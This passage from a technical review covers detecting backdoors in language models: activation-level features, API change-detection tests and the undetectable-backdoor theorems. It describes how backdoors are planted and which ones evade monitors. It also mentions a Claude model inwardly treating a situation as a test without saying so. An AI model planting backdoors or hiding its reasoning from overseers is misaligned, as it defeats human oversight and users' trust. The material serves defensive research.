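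Antoun and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the models' activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a list of many thousands. The researchers looked for features that were active on triggered prompts but inactive on ordinary text and on plain requests to translate text into French or German. They scored each feature by F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of flagged inputs that contain the trigger). The best features scored a perfect 1.0.

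These features came from autoencoders trained on text in which about 1% of the examples contained a trigger. Autoencoders trained without the trigger are more relevant to a checker who doesn't know it. Their best features still scored 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German in the 16th of the 32 layers. But the researchers used triggered prompts to pick these features from thousands, which such a checker couldn't do.

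The results also depended heavily on the layer. After the final layer, the best French feature was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its activations came from them. It mostly represented ordinary French. A monitor at that point would detect that the model was about to write French, which is normal for Gaperon.

The findings are compatible because one attention head can write many directions into the activations. A trigger can therefore use the same heads as ordinary French and still leave its own direction. Antoun and colleagues present their work as an extension of the earlier study, which was by the same team.

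It is still unclear whether a detector could detect that direction without being given it in advance. Suppose, as a made-up example, that an activation vector has 4,096 independent values and a trigger shifts one of them by five standard deviations. A detector that watched only that value would have an AUC above 0.999. The Mahalanobis distance adds up the squared deviations of all 4,096 values, so random variation in the others would almost hide the shift, and the AUC would be about 0.58. Nobody in these studies ran an anomaly detector on Gaperon, so it is unknown how much one would miss there.

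### Features shared by different backdoors

A checker could learn the direction in advance if different backdoors produced the same one. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) report evidence that many do in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*. They planted backdoors in six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The backdoor behaviours included answering harmful requests, refusing harmless ones, giving dangerous advice to users from a particular country and reversing the sentiment of a review.

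They ran a clean model and its backdoored version on the same triggered prompts and used a sparse autoencoder to find the ten features that differed most. In the eight-billion-parameter Qwen model, five features recurred in at least two of the three backdoors used for this search. Suppressing these features often weakened other backdoors. Suppressing one of them cut the success of the reversed-sentiment backdoor by 96% and of the dangerous-advice backdoor by 79%.

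They trained a classifier on ten features from one backdoor, which made a model answer harmful requests, and applied it unchanged to the other backdoors. The table shows the classifier's AUCs for telling triggered prompts from clean ones, with those of the best single feature for comparison.

| Model | Classifier | Best single feature |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.68 | 0.78 |
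| Qwen3 32B | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.81 |

These figures show that some signal carries over between backdoors, but they are too low to use alone for monitoring. An operator also wouldn't know beforehand which single feature would work best. On the largest Qwen model, a simpler probe for misaligned behaviour scored 0.70, slightly better than the classifier.

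The method worked least well on direct weight editing, which can make the smallest changes. Mahmoud and colleagues planted the reversed-sentiment backdoor once with LoRA and once by editing the weights with BadEdit. The feature that cut the LoRA version's success by 96% cut the edited version's by only 42%, and no other shared feature cut it more. They conclude that some backdoors use other or more widely spread mechanisms. The study included only one edited backdoor, so it doesn't show whether small edits in general escape the method.

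This work does not contradict the circuit studies either. The Gaperon triggers entered during the original training and lead to behaviour that is normal for the model. Most of the backdoors that Mahmoud and colleagues studied came from fine-tuning and made the model behave unusually. The shared features may represent a switch from one mode of behaviour to another, though the researchers say their exact role is still unclear. Finding the features required a clean copy of the model and backdoors with known triggers, so someone has to do this for each base model before an operator can use the features against unknown backdoors.

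### Reading activations as text

Some newer tools for inspecting activations produce a readable description instead of a distance. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. It consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation vector into a short text, and the second estimates the vector from that text alone. Training rewards the pair when the estimate is close to the original vector.

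This training does not directly reward texts for being true or easy to understand. In tests on three Claude models, the texts still became more informative as training went on. For example, they could mention a user's occupation when the conversation only implied it.

Anthropic used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Some of the texts indicated that the model was treating a situation as a test without mentioning this in its written output, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked such findings with independent methods. On a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with the tool did better than those without it, and some succeeded without access to the model's training data. The researchers released trained versions for popular open models so that outside checkers can try them.

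Unlike a Mahalanobis distance, a text description can suggest why an input is suspicious, which is useful to an operator worried about backdoors. But the description can also be fluent without matching the model's computation, a kind of error that a distance can't make.

Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely to work that could improve safety within about 18 months, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), which Anthropic published on 3 December. One reason is a concern that a model's written reasoning will become a poorer guide to what it computes. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

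Lindsey writes that this concern makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. The team's monitoring work is aimed at misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't reveal in its text, a broader category than planted backdoors.

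## Monitoring a model that is reachable only through an API

A customer who rents access to a model can't see its weights or activations, or check a hash of its files without receiving them. But the customer can send the same requests again later and use a statistical test to check whether the replies still follow the same distribution. One unfamiliar reply doesn't prove that the model has changed, because the software picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so replies normally vary anyway.

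The test checks whether the current distribution of replies, Q, is the same as the original distribution, P, regardless of what might have caused a difference. New weights can make Q differ from P, and so can an instruction that the provider adds to every request or a soft prompt that the service loads.

### Comparing whole replies

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, worked with ordinary text replies. They asked models to continue 25 short passages from Wikipedia and collected up to 50 tokens each time. To compare two replies, their test counts the positions where both have the same token. It then computes

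D = M(P, P) + M(Q, Q) − 2 · M(P, Q)

where M(P, P) is the average number of matches between two original replies, M(Q, Q) is the average between two current ones, and M(P, Q) is the average between one of each. If replies match in 12 positions within each set but in only 10 across the sets, D is 12 + 12 − 20 = 4. If nothing has changed, D should be close to zero.

With ten replies per prompt and a false positive rate of 5%, the test typically detected compressed or watermarked models 77.4% of the time. It also detected fine-tuned models more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the training data was computer code. The test prompts therefore don't have to be about the same subject as the change.

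In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints for Meta's Llama models, where an endpoint is one model offered by one provider. The replies from 11 endpoints differed from those of the weights Meta had published. Each test cost less than a dollar, which is cheap for a single audit but adds up for a customer who checks every hour.

### Log-probability tracking

Along with the text, some APIs return the log probabilities of the most likely candidates for each token, usually between 5 and 20. These are natural logarithms, so a probability of 50% appears as −0.69 and one of 1% as −4.6. They describe the model's output distribution directly, whereas a text reply is only one random draw from it.

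*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test based on log probabilities. The customer sends a very short prompt, such as the letter "x", and asks for one token of output. Even identical requests return slightly different log probabilities, because the server processes each request alongside other people's and may use different hardware each time. The customer therefore repeats the request N times to set a baseline and N times again later.

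The test lists every token that appears in any of the replies. If one reply omits a token, the test fills in the lowest value in that reply, since the missing value can't be higher. It then averages each token's log probability over the N earlier requests and over the N later ones, and computes

S = (1/n) · Σ | average before − average after |

where the sum runs over the n tokens. The following made-up example has two tokens and four requests from each period.

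| Request | Token A, before | Token B, before | Token A, after | Token B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.50 | −1.20 | −0.58 | −1.10 |
| 2 | −0.52 | −1.18 | −0.60 | −1.08 |
| 3 | −0.48 | −1.22 | −0.56 | −1.12 |
| 4 | −0.50 | −1.20 | −0.58 | −1.10 |
| Average | −0.50 | −1.20 | −0.58 | −1.10 |

The averages differ by 0.08 for token A and 0.10 for token B, so S is 0.09. To judge whether this could be due to chance, the test pools the eight requests, divides them into two groups of four in other ways, and recomputes S each time. Swapping the first request from each period, for instance, lowers S to 0.045. Of the 70 possible divisions, only the real one and the same division with its two groups swapped give a value as high as 0.09. The p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03, so a customer who accepts a false positive rate of 5% would conclude that the service has changed.

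In this example, the probability of token A fell from about 61% to 56%. A customer who could see only the chosen tokens and counted how often token A appeared would need more than 1,700 replies from each period to have an 80% chance of noticing the drop.

### The TinyChange benchmark

To measure how small a change the test can detect, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange. It contains 58 altered versions of each of five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned some versions, with or without LoRA, on 1 to 512 conversations, one per training step. In others, they set a share of the weights to zero or added random noise to all the weights.

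One study compared log-probability tracking with model equality testing and with a test that tracks a model's accuracy on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. Each test used ten replies per prompt from each model. The costs assume one round of requests an hour at the price of OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

| Method | AUC | 95% confidence interval | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 | $0.14 |
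| Algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 | $146 |

The first two confidence intervals overlap, so the difference in AUC between those methods is uncertain. Their costs differ by a factor of more than 2,000. But $0.14 pays for only one request an hour, so collecting ten replies after a change would take ten hours.

Log-probability tracking could detect a single step of full fine-tuning. It also had an AUC of at least 0.9 when the researchers removed only about 0.1% of the weights. The algebra questions reached that AUC only when about 6% of the weights were removed, and model equality testing only when half were removed.

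All three methods were much worse at detecting LoRA fine-tuning. Chauvin and colleagues attribute this to the size of the change, which they measured as the norm of the difference between the original and fine-tuned weights of a small Qwen model.

| Training steps | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 16 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 256 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.5 × 10⁻³ |

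After 256 steps, LoRA had moved the weights about as far as one step of full fine-tuning. The studies of trigger searches and activation monitors provided no such direct evidence that smaller changes are harder to detect. The norm of the weight change may not be the whole explanation, though, because it predicted a change's side effects poorly in the experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues.

The LoRA results also don't show that a working LoRA backdoor would escape detection, because the benchmark's LoRA runs were short and used a very low learning rate. Training that reliably plants a new behaviour would probably change the weights much more.

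### Watching 189 real endpoints

The researchers then used the method on 189 endpoints from ten providers, sending each one a request every hour for more than four months. They compared each group of 24 replies with the 24 before it. To limit false alarms, they reported a change only if S was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint.

This rule is far less sensitive than the test in the benchmark. An S of 1 means the probability of a typical listed token has risen or fallen by a factor of about 2.7. The rule would have missed the change in the made-up example, which had an S of 0.09. It is therefore unclear whether anyone could detect a single fine-tuning step in a live service without many false alarms.

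The rule flagged 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three of these suspected changes were to models with openly published weights, which customers might expect to stay the same. In one case the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer.

Nobody outside the providers knows how many of the 37 suspected changes were real. When the researchers asked four companies about earlier ones, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

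This method works only on endpoints that return log probabilities. Of the 710 endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, 164 (23%) returned them.

### Inputs on which a model is undecided

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, February 2026) describes Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), a method that needs only the text of the replies. A border input is a prompt for which two or more tokens are practically tied as the model's first choice.

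The method relies on temperature, a setting that many APIs let customers choose. If z is a token's score and T is the temperature, the token's probability is

p = e^(z/T) / Σ e^(z′/T)

where the sum runs over the scores z′ of all tokens. Suppose two tokens have equal scores and no other token comes close, so each has a probability of 50%. A small change to the model then raises one score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises only to 50.25%. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, so a few replies are enough to notice.

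For small changes, the strength of the signal relative to the random variation in the replies follows from

SNR² = Var(Δz) / T²

Here Δz is the amount by which the change moves each token's score, and the variance weights the tokens by their current probabilities. If one token has the highest score, its probability approaches 1 as the temperature T falls. The variance then shrinks faster than T², and the signal disappears. If two tokens tie for the highest score, each one's probability approaches one half. Unless the change moves both scores equally, the variance stays above zero and the signal grows without limit.

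Exact ties between the two most likely next tokens should almost never occur, but rounding and small fluctuations on the server make them common enough to use. B3IT sends many one-token prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that get more than one answer. If two answers to a prompt are equally likely, both will appear in three tries 75% of the time. B3IT then collects 50 replies to each prompt it kept as a baseline.

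Later checks compare new replies with this baseline. The simplest rule raises an alarm if a token appears in only one of the two sets. If k tokens are tied and the sets contain n₁ and n₂ replies, the chance of a false alarm is at most

k(1 − 1/k)^n₁ + k(1 − 1/k)^n₂

For an input with two tied tokens, a baseline of 50 replies and ten new ones, the chance of a false alarm is about 0.2%. With only three new replies, it is 25%, the chance that three coin flips all land the same way. Across five such inputs with three new replies each, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 76%.

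The experiments used five inputs and three new replies for each, but with a graded measure instead of this strict rule. The measure was half the sum of the absolute differences in token frequencies, averaged over the inputs. An input scores 0.5 if its replies were evenly split between two tokens and are now always one of them.

On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT had an AUC of 0.90, and 0.87 for a single step of full fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year, compared with $67 for the best earlier text-only method to reach an AUC of 0.88. The $2.20 covers 15 requests an hour, so each request costs about as much as one in log-probability tracking.

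The researchers tried 1,000 prompts on each of 131 inexpensive endpoints and found at least one border input on 73% of them. More prompts, and more queries to reasoning models, raised the share to 78%. They also monitored 53 endpoints from an earlier selection once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in the public changelog of the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

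In this test, a change counted only if the measure stayed low for at least four days and then high for at least four more. That rule filters out brief disturbances, but it is too slow to protect a customer in the first days after a harmful update.

### Backdoors behind ordinary replies

TinyChange includes no backdoors or other changes that depend on a trigger. A test prompt such as "x" is very unlikely to contain an unknown trigger, so the test can detect a backdoor only if planting it also changed the model's replies to prompts without the trigger.

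Some backdoors have no such side effects. When Yang and colleagues edited the embedding of one word, for example, the model's predictions on text without that word did not change. But tests with Wikipedia prompts detected that a model had been trained on code, which suggests that a backdoor planted by training would often affect unrelated replies too.

Bai, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ESF*, tested a method for detecting tampering through an API. The model's owner uses the weights to find prompts whose replies are especially sensitive to changes in the model, then records every token that the intact model could plausibly give at certain positions. Anyone can later send these prompts through the API, and a token outside the recorded set counts as evidence of tampering. With five prompts, the method detected fine-tuning, compression and planted backdoors at least 99.2% of the time.

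A follow-up, *RESF* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2025), also distinguishes tampering from a change of temperature. If the original model gives three answers with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, halving the temperature squares these values and rescales them to 78%, 20% and 2%. But no temperature setting can make the second answer more likely than the first. The method detected very light LoRA fine-tuning up to 98.8% of the time.

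These results show that a text-only test can detect some small or malicious changes when the model's owner helps prepare it. A customer can't create the test prompts for a closed model, and someone trustworthy has to store and distribute them. A provider that recognised the prompts could also treat them differently from ordinary requests.

### Choosing a baseline

All these tests, like a hash comparison, miss backdoors such as Gaperon's built-in trigger that were already present when the customer recorded the baseline.

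A customer can compare the provider's replies with those from an independent reference. For an open model, the reference can be a trusted copy of the weights that the customer runs. For a closed model bought through a reseller, it can be the developer's own API. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested such comparisons on 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. They repeatedly asked each model to choose from a short list, such as numbers or colours, and compared how often it gave each answer.

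For the four models with detailed cost figures, an audit of 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048. It distinguished the advertised model from 15 possible substitutes more than 99.5% of the time. But it also often raised an alarm when only the model's settings had changed. After slight changes such as a neutral system prompt or a shorter limit on replies, Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of the time, while the other three failed frequently in some cases. After instructions such as answering in lowercase or in a fixed format, DeepSeek Flash passed at most 1% of the time.

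Other tests identify which known model is answering, instead of looking for any change. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) applied one to 165 models, using a single token from each reply. At the threshold where false alarms and misses were equally common, both rates were 7.3%. Such a test can expose a provider that has substituted a cheaper model, but it is not designed to detect a slight edit to the right one.

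*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used model equality testing on unofficial resellers. It warns that a reseller that passes may still not be serving the model faithfully, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

### What providers disclose about updates

After an alarm, the customer must still find out the cause, which may be innocent or malicious. In 2025, xAI's Grok chatbot on X ran with altered system prompts three times. xAI blamed two of the changes on rogue employees and one on a faulty update. In the same year, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic made Claude's replies worse for weeks, at one point affecting 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Either kind of event could shift the distribution of replies, and the customer could not tell from the size of the shift whether anyone had intended harm.

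The simplest way to explain an alarm is to find a matching announcement. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined how often this is possible. They define a silent update as a change that materially affects users but that no public disclosure links to a named version and a date. They scored nine model developers and seven hosting companies on their public documents and ordinary API access. The developers averaged 44% of the available points, ranging from 22% for Meta to 63% for Cohere.

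| What the developer provides | Developers out of nine |
|---|---|
| Versioned or dated model names in the API | 9 |
| Public release notes or changelog | 8 |
| Quantitative safety results | 7 |
| A list of which version each general name currently refers to | 2 |
| Notes that flag safety-relevant changes | 2 |
| A way for outsiders to confirm that the served model is the one evaluated | 0 |

Most changelogs record new models and prices, but fewer than half of the developers document changes in the behaviour of existing versions. Harmless updates often go unannounced, so a missing entry is weak evidence that an unexplained change was unauthorised.

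DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases over 19 months, so a test of that name should have raised alarms over ordinary updates, even if nothing was wrong. Monitoring a dated version name, where the developer offers one, avoids these alarms, but the provider can still change the hardware, the system prompt or the safety filters around the model.

Hosting companies make their own changes to how they serve a model. Of the seven companies examined, only Together AI discloses how many bits it uses to store each model's weights. Azure applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, while OpenAI's own API does not. A baseline recorded at one company may therefore not match the same model served by another.

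Replicate, another hosting company, shows that better disclosure is technically possible. It labels each model version with a hash of its content and keeps old versions available. A customer can record the label with the baseline and, after an alarm, check whether the label has changed. The customer still has to trust Replicate to run the labeled version.

Without such a label, a customer can ask the provider, compare the service with another endpoint for the same model, and repeat tests of the tasks that matter most to them. But Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could be read as restricting it. Cohere explicitly prohibits benchmarking, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader rules against using their services to develop competing products. A customer who plans regular monitoring may therefore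 need the provider's written permission.

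## What no efficient check can rule out

Every check described so far has missed some backdoors, but a better check might catch them. For certain models, however, cryptographers have proved that no practical check can detect certain backdoors. The proofs assume that particular mathematical problems are hard, and none covers the language models people use today.

### What "undetectable" means in a proof

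Most later work uses the definitions in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022). The paper's example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The model is accurate on the bank's test data, but the company keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can get any application approved by changing it slightly, for instance in the last digits of the requested amount. Most backdoors in earlier sections respond to a fixed trigger or topic, whereas anyone who holds this key can alter any input so that it triggers the backdoor.

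The definition compares models that the company has backdoored with models from honest training. A check receives one model and either flags it or passes it. The check's advantage is

advantage = | recall − false positive rate |

The made-up check from earlier, with 85% recall and a 2% false positive rate, has an advantage of 0.83, compared with 0 for guessing. A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient check has a negligible advantage. "Negligible" means the advantage shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and so on as n, the size of the problem, grows. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. If the time grows as n³, for example, doubling n multiplies it by eight. Trying every possible key of n bits is not efficient, because each extra bit doubles the time.

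Undetectability has two versions, depending on what the checker can see. In the black-box version, the checker can only submit inputs and read outputs, like an API customer. In the white-box version, the checker has the complete model, including every weight, and still can't tell whether it was maliciously changed.

Both versions are computational, meaning that clean and backdoored models may differ, but finding the difference would take too long. Statistical undetectability is stronger in one respect, because it also applies to checkers with unlimited computing power. It requires the two groups of models to be so similar that no check can do much better than guessing. Total variation distance measures how far apart the groups are. It is the largest difference any check could achieve between the share of backdoored models it flags and the share of clean ones. If the distance is 0.1, a check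 that flags 2% of clean models can flag at most 12% of backdoored ones.

Computational guarantees describe what happens as n grows, so they do not give the number of hours a checker would need for a model of a particular size.

### What the 2022 theorems cover

The black-box theorem applies to any classifier, however it was trained. It assumes only that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. These are called one-way functions, and the standard candidate is multiplying two large primes. A computer can do this quickly, but no published method lets an ordinary computer quickly recover the primes from a large enough product.

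Under this assumption, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient black-box check detects. Even someone who can query both the original and the backdoored model can't find an input on which the two differ. The backdoor is also non-replicable, which means seeing triggered inputs doesn't help someone who lacks the key make new ones.

Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide this backdoor from a checker who reads the weights. Reading them would not help the checker find an input that sets off the backdoor, but it might reveal that the model contains something unusual. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes an earlier result of this kind for transformer language models. In that result, no efficient search can find an input that sets off the backdoor, even with full access to the weights. The backdoor is not fully white-box undetectable, however, so inspecting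 the weights may still reveal it.

The 2022 white-box theorems cover much less. They apply to two kinds of network with a single hidden layer, in which the first set of weights is random and never trained. The trainer uses the agreed data and training method, and tampers only with the random numbers. No efficient check can then distinguish the resulting model from an honest one, even with access to all the weights and the training data.

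The proofs work by reduction. They show how to turn any efficient check for these backdoors into an efficient solution to a well-known hard problem, so if that problem has no efficient solution, no efficient check exists.

For one kind of network, the hard problem is to find roughly the shortest step between two points in a lattice, which is a regular grid of points. This is easy in two dimensions, but no known method is fast for general lattices in hundreds of dimensions. For the other kind, the hard problem is sparse PCA, which means telling pure random noise from noise that varies slightly more in one hidden direction involving only a few coordinates. Researchers believe sparse PCA is hard because it is related to the problem of finding a small group of people who all know one another in a huge random network of acquaintances.

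Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built a version of the lattice-based backdoor and found no difference between backdoored and clean models in statistical tests. But an undetectable backdoor may still not be useful. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool such a model even more effectively than those made with the key. This backdoor is also replicable, meaning that anyone who sees one triggered input can make others.

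### Extensions to larger models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended white-box undetectability to networks of any depth. Its theorem assumes that the supplier obfuscates every model before releasing it, for example to protect trade secrets. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is very hard to understand. The theorem requires indistinguishability obfuscation, which makes it infeasible to tell which of two equivalent programs was obfuscated.

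The theorem therefore shows only that a checker can't tell backdoored obfuscated models from harmless obfuscated ones. A checker might still notice the obfuscation, and a buyer could refuse obfuscated models. The method is also far too slow for practical use, and Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical.

The result extends to language models under the further assumption that a suitable steganographic function exists, meaning one that hides a message in ordinary-looking text. This is the only one of these white-box theorems that covers language models, but nobody releases language models obfuscated in this way.

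Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, study a more practical case, that of ordinary pre-trained image classifiers, including vision transformers. A finished model has one fixed set of weights, so there is no natural group of clean models to compare it with. The researchers create such a group by adding random noise to some of the original weights. If the classifier's decisions are clear-cut enough, the noise does not change them. They prove that, if sparse PCA is hard, no efficient check can reliably tell the backdoored model from one that contains only noise.

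They also tested the backdoor on nine combinations of model and image collection. On one standard collection, it worked more than 93% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary images was 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points lower than the original model's. Three published detectors had an average advantage of 0.12. At that advantage, a check that flags 5% of clean models would flag about 17% of the backdoored ones.

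An eight-point drop could make a buyer suspicious if the original model's score is public. Someone with a trusted copy of the original would also see immediately that the weights had changed. Under the theorem's assumption, they could not tell whether the change was harmless noise or a backdoor, but adding noise to a finished model is unusual, so the supplier would have to explain it.

The theorem that Bogdanov and colleagues published in July 2026 shows that a malicious change can be statistically undetectable, which does not depend on any problem being computationally hard. It covers deep feedforward networks, which pass data through their layers in one direction, under three conditions. The first layer must be random and untrained, with fewer outputs than inputs. In the remaining layers, small changes must not have very large effects, and large changes must not have very small ones. The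 inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values.

If the first layer turns n input values into m, the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is roughly √(m/n). With 10,000 inputs and 100 outputs, that is about 0.1, although the exact bound includes other factors that grow slowly. The distance is small but not negligible, so a check could do slightly better than guessing.

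This backdoor lets the trainer take any input and find a different one that the model represents almost identically, which could cause a false match in a recognition system. It does not make the model give an answer the attacker chooses. The claim that nobody else can find such pairs rests on the hardness of lattice problems. A checker with unlimited computing power could find them, but models of this type without the backdoor contain such pairs too, so finding one would not prove tampering.

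| Result | Models covered | Clean comparison | Assumption | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, black-box | Any classifier | The same classifier without the backdoor | One-way functions | Almost none in the outputs; no limit in the weights |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, white-box | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer | An honestly trained model | Lattice problems or sparse PCA | All the random weights can differ |
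| Kalavasis and colleagues | Obfuscated networks and language models | An honestly obfuscated model | One-way functions and obfuscation, plus steganography for language models | The whole network is rewritten |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Pre-trained image classifiers | The original model with added noise | Sparse PCA | A sparse change, hidden by noise in more weights |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a random first layer | An honestly trained model | None for undetectability | The whole first layer can differ |

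The changes in the table are hard to detect because they look like ordinary randomness or because obfuscation hides them, not because they are small. In most of these results, the backdoored model can differ from a particular clean model in a large share of its weights. Only the result of Choudhary and colleagues involves a change that is small by a measure used earlier, the number of altered weights, and even there the noise alters many more.

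### How firm the assumptions are

Nobody has proved that any of these problems is hard. Cryptographers believe they are hard because many people have tried and failed to solve them, but that belief could be wrong. In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues wrote that neural networks had not broken any standard cryptographic method and that nobody expected them to. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

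The companies add that the new US standards for resisting quantum computers, several of which rely on lattices, are not affected. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, says that Anthropic separately reported a new quantum method for attacking certain structured lattices. Against the standards now in use, the method would take vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks. It matters because security would grow more slowly than expected if someone scaled those standards up. A result can therefore change how security grows with size without making an attack practical at the sizes in use, and this distinction also matters when reading the backdoor theorems.

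Anthropic found no faster attack on unstructured lattices, and CIRG says its other findings strengthen the case for relying on them. The 2022 backdoor theorem uses unstructured lattices, so its assumption still stands. Neither announcement mentions sparse PCA.

If one of these assumptions failed, the corresponding proof would no longer rule out an efficient detector, but checkers would not automatically have one. The reduction shows how to use a detector to solve the hard problem, so a solution to that problem would not necessarily provide a detector.

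### When defence is provably possible

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, proved a more encouraging result by changing the checker's task. The checker does not have to judge a model in isolation, but sees the model together with one input and has to decide whether that input is a trigger. This is the position of an operator who screens live requests. The researchers describe the task as a game for functions that answer yes or no:

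1. The attacker chooses an original function and the distribution from which inputs come.
2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function that gives a different answer on the trigger but differs from the original on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to say which.

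Whether the defender can win depends on how flexible the available functions are. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures this flexibility as the size of the largest set of inputs that the functions can label in every possible way.

Rules of the form "a temperature is a fever if it is at least t" have VC dimension 1. A single temperature, such as 38°C, is a fever under some of these rules and normal under others. But given any two temperatures, such as 37°C and 39°C, no rule makes the lower one a fever and the higher one normal. Rules of the form "label a temperature yes if it is between a and b" have VC dimension 2. They can label two temperatures in all four ways, but given any three, such as 36°C, 38°C and 40°C, no rule labels the outer two yes and the middle one no.

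Low flexibility restricts the attacker. Suppose a clinic's rule calls any temperature of 38°C or above a fever, and the random trigger is 36.6°C. To make the rule call 36.6°C a fever, the attacker has to lower the threshold to 36.6°C or below, which also changes the answer for everyone between 36.6°C and 38°C. If the attacker may change at most 0.1% of cases, the trigger has to fall among the 0.1% of patients just below the original threshold or the 0.1% just above it, and the chance of that is at most 0.2%. A class of rules that could give any answer to any temperature would let the attacker change the answer for 36.6°C alone.

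Christiano and colleagues prove that the best possible chance of winning, for a defender with unlimited time, is

max( ½, 1 − Θ(VC · ε) )

where Θ stands for "up to a constant factor". The defence therefore works well if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension.

Their defender runs the suspect function on a random sample of inputs and uses only those outputs to predict the answer for the input in question. The sample is small enough that it probably contains none of the altered inputs, so the prediction should match the original function. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and rejects the input if most predictions disagree with the suspect function's answer. With the constants in the published proof sketch, this defender wins at least about 98.5% of the time when the VC dimension is 1,000 and ε is one in a million.

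This general method takes exponential time, but for some simple classes of functions the defender can be fast. If an efficient algorithm can learn a class from examples, an efficient defence exists for it. Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, allow an even simpler defence when all inputs are equally likely. Singling out a rare input takes many questions, so the defender can reject any input that leads to an unusually long path. In a tree with 1,000 end points, a random input has at most a 0.1% chance of reaching an end point 20 or more questions deep.

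The decision-tree defence relies on how the function computes its answer, as activation screening does in a language model. But Christiano and colleagues also give an example of a backdoored logical formula whose parts each receive only common patterns of inputs. Checking each part separately would miss the backdoor, although rewriting the formula makes it visible.

No efficient defence is possible for the most flexible classes. The proof covers logical circuits of moderate size and assumes that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Large neural networks can imitate such circuits, so no efficient defence can work for every network. Networks produced by ordinary training might still be easier to defend, but neither result shows whether they are.

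The random trigger is essential. Suppose every function returns yes on exactly one input, which gives a VC dimension of 1. If the attacker knew the trigger in advance, the original function could return yes on the trigger, and the backdoored one could return yes on some other random input instead. The defender would then see a function that returns yes on one random input and no on the trigger, which is also random. An honest function paired with a random input looks the same, so the defender could only guess.

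Real attackers usually choose their own triggers, often before they choose or train the model. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that an operator can catch them, even if the model is simple. It also does not contradict the 2022 results, where the checker receives no suspicious input.

### Does this make checking useless?

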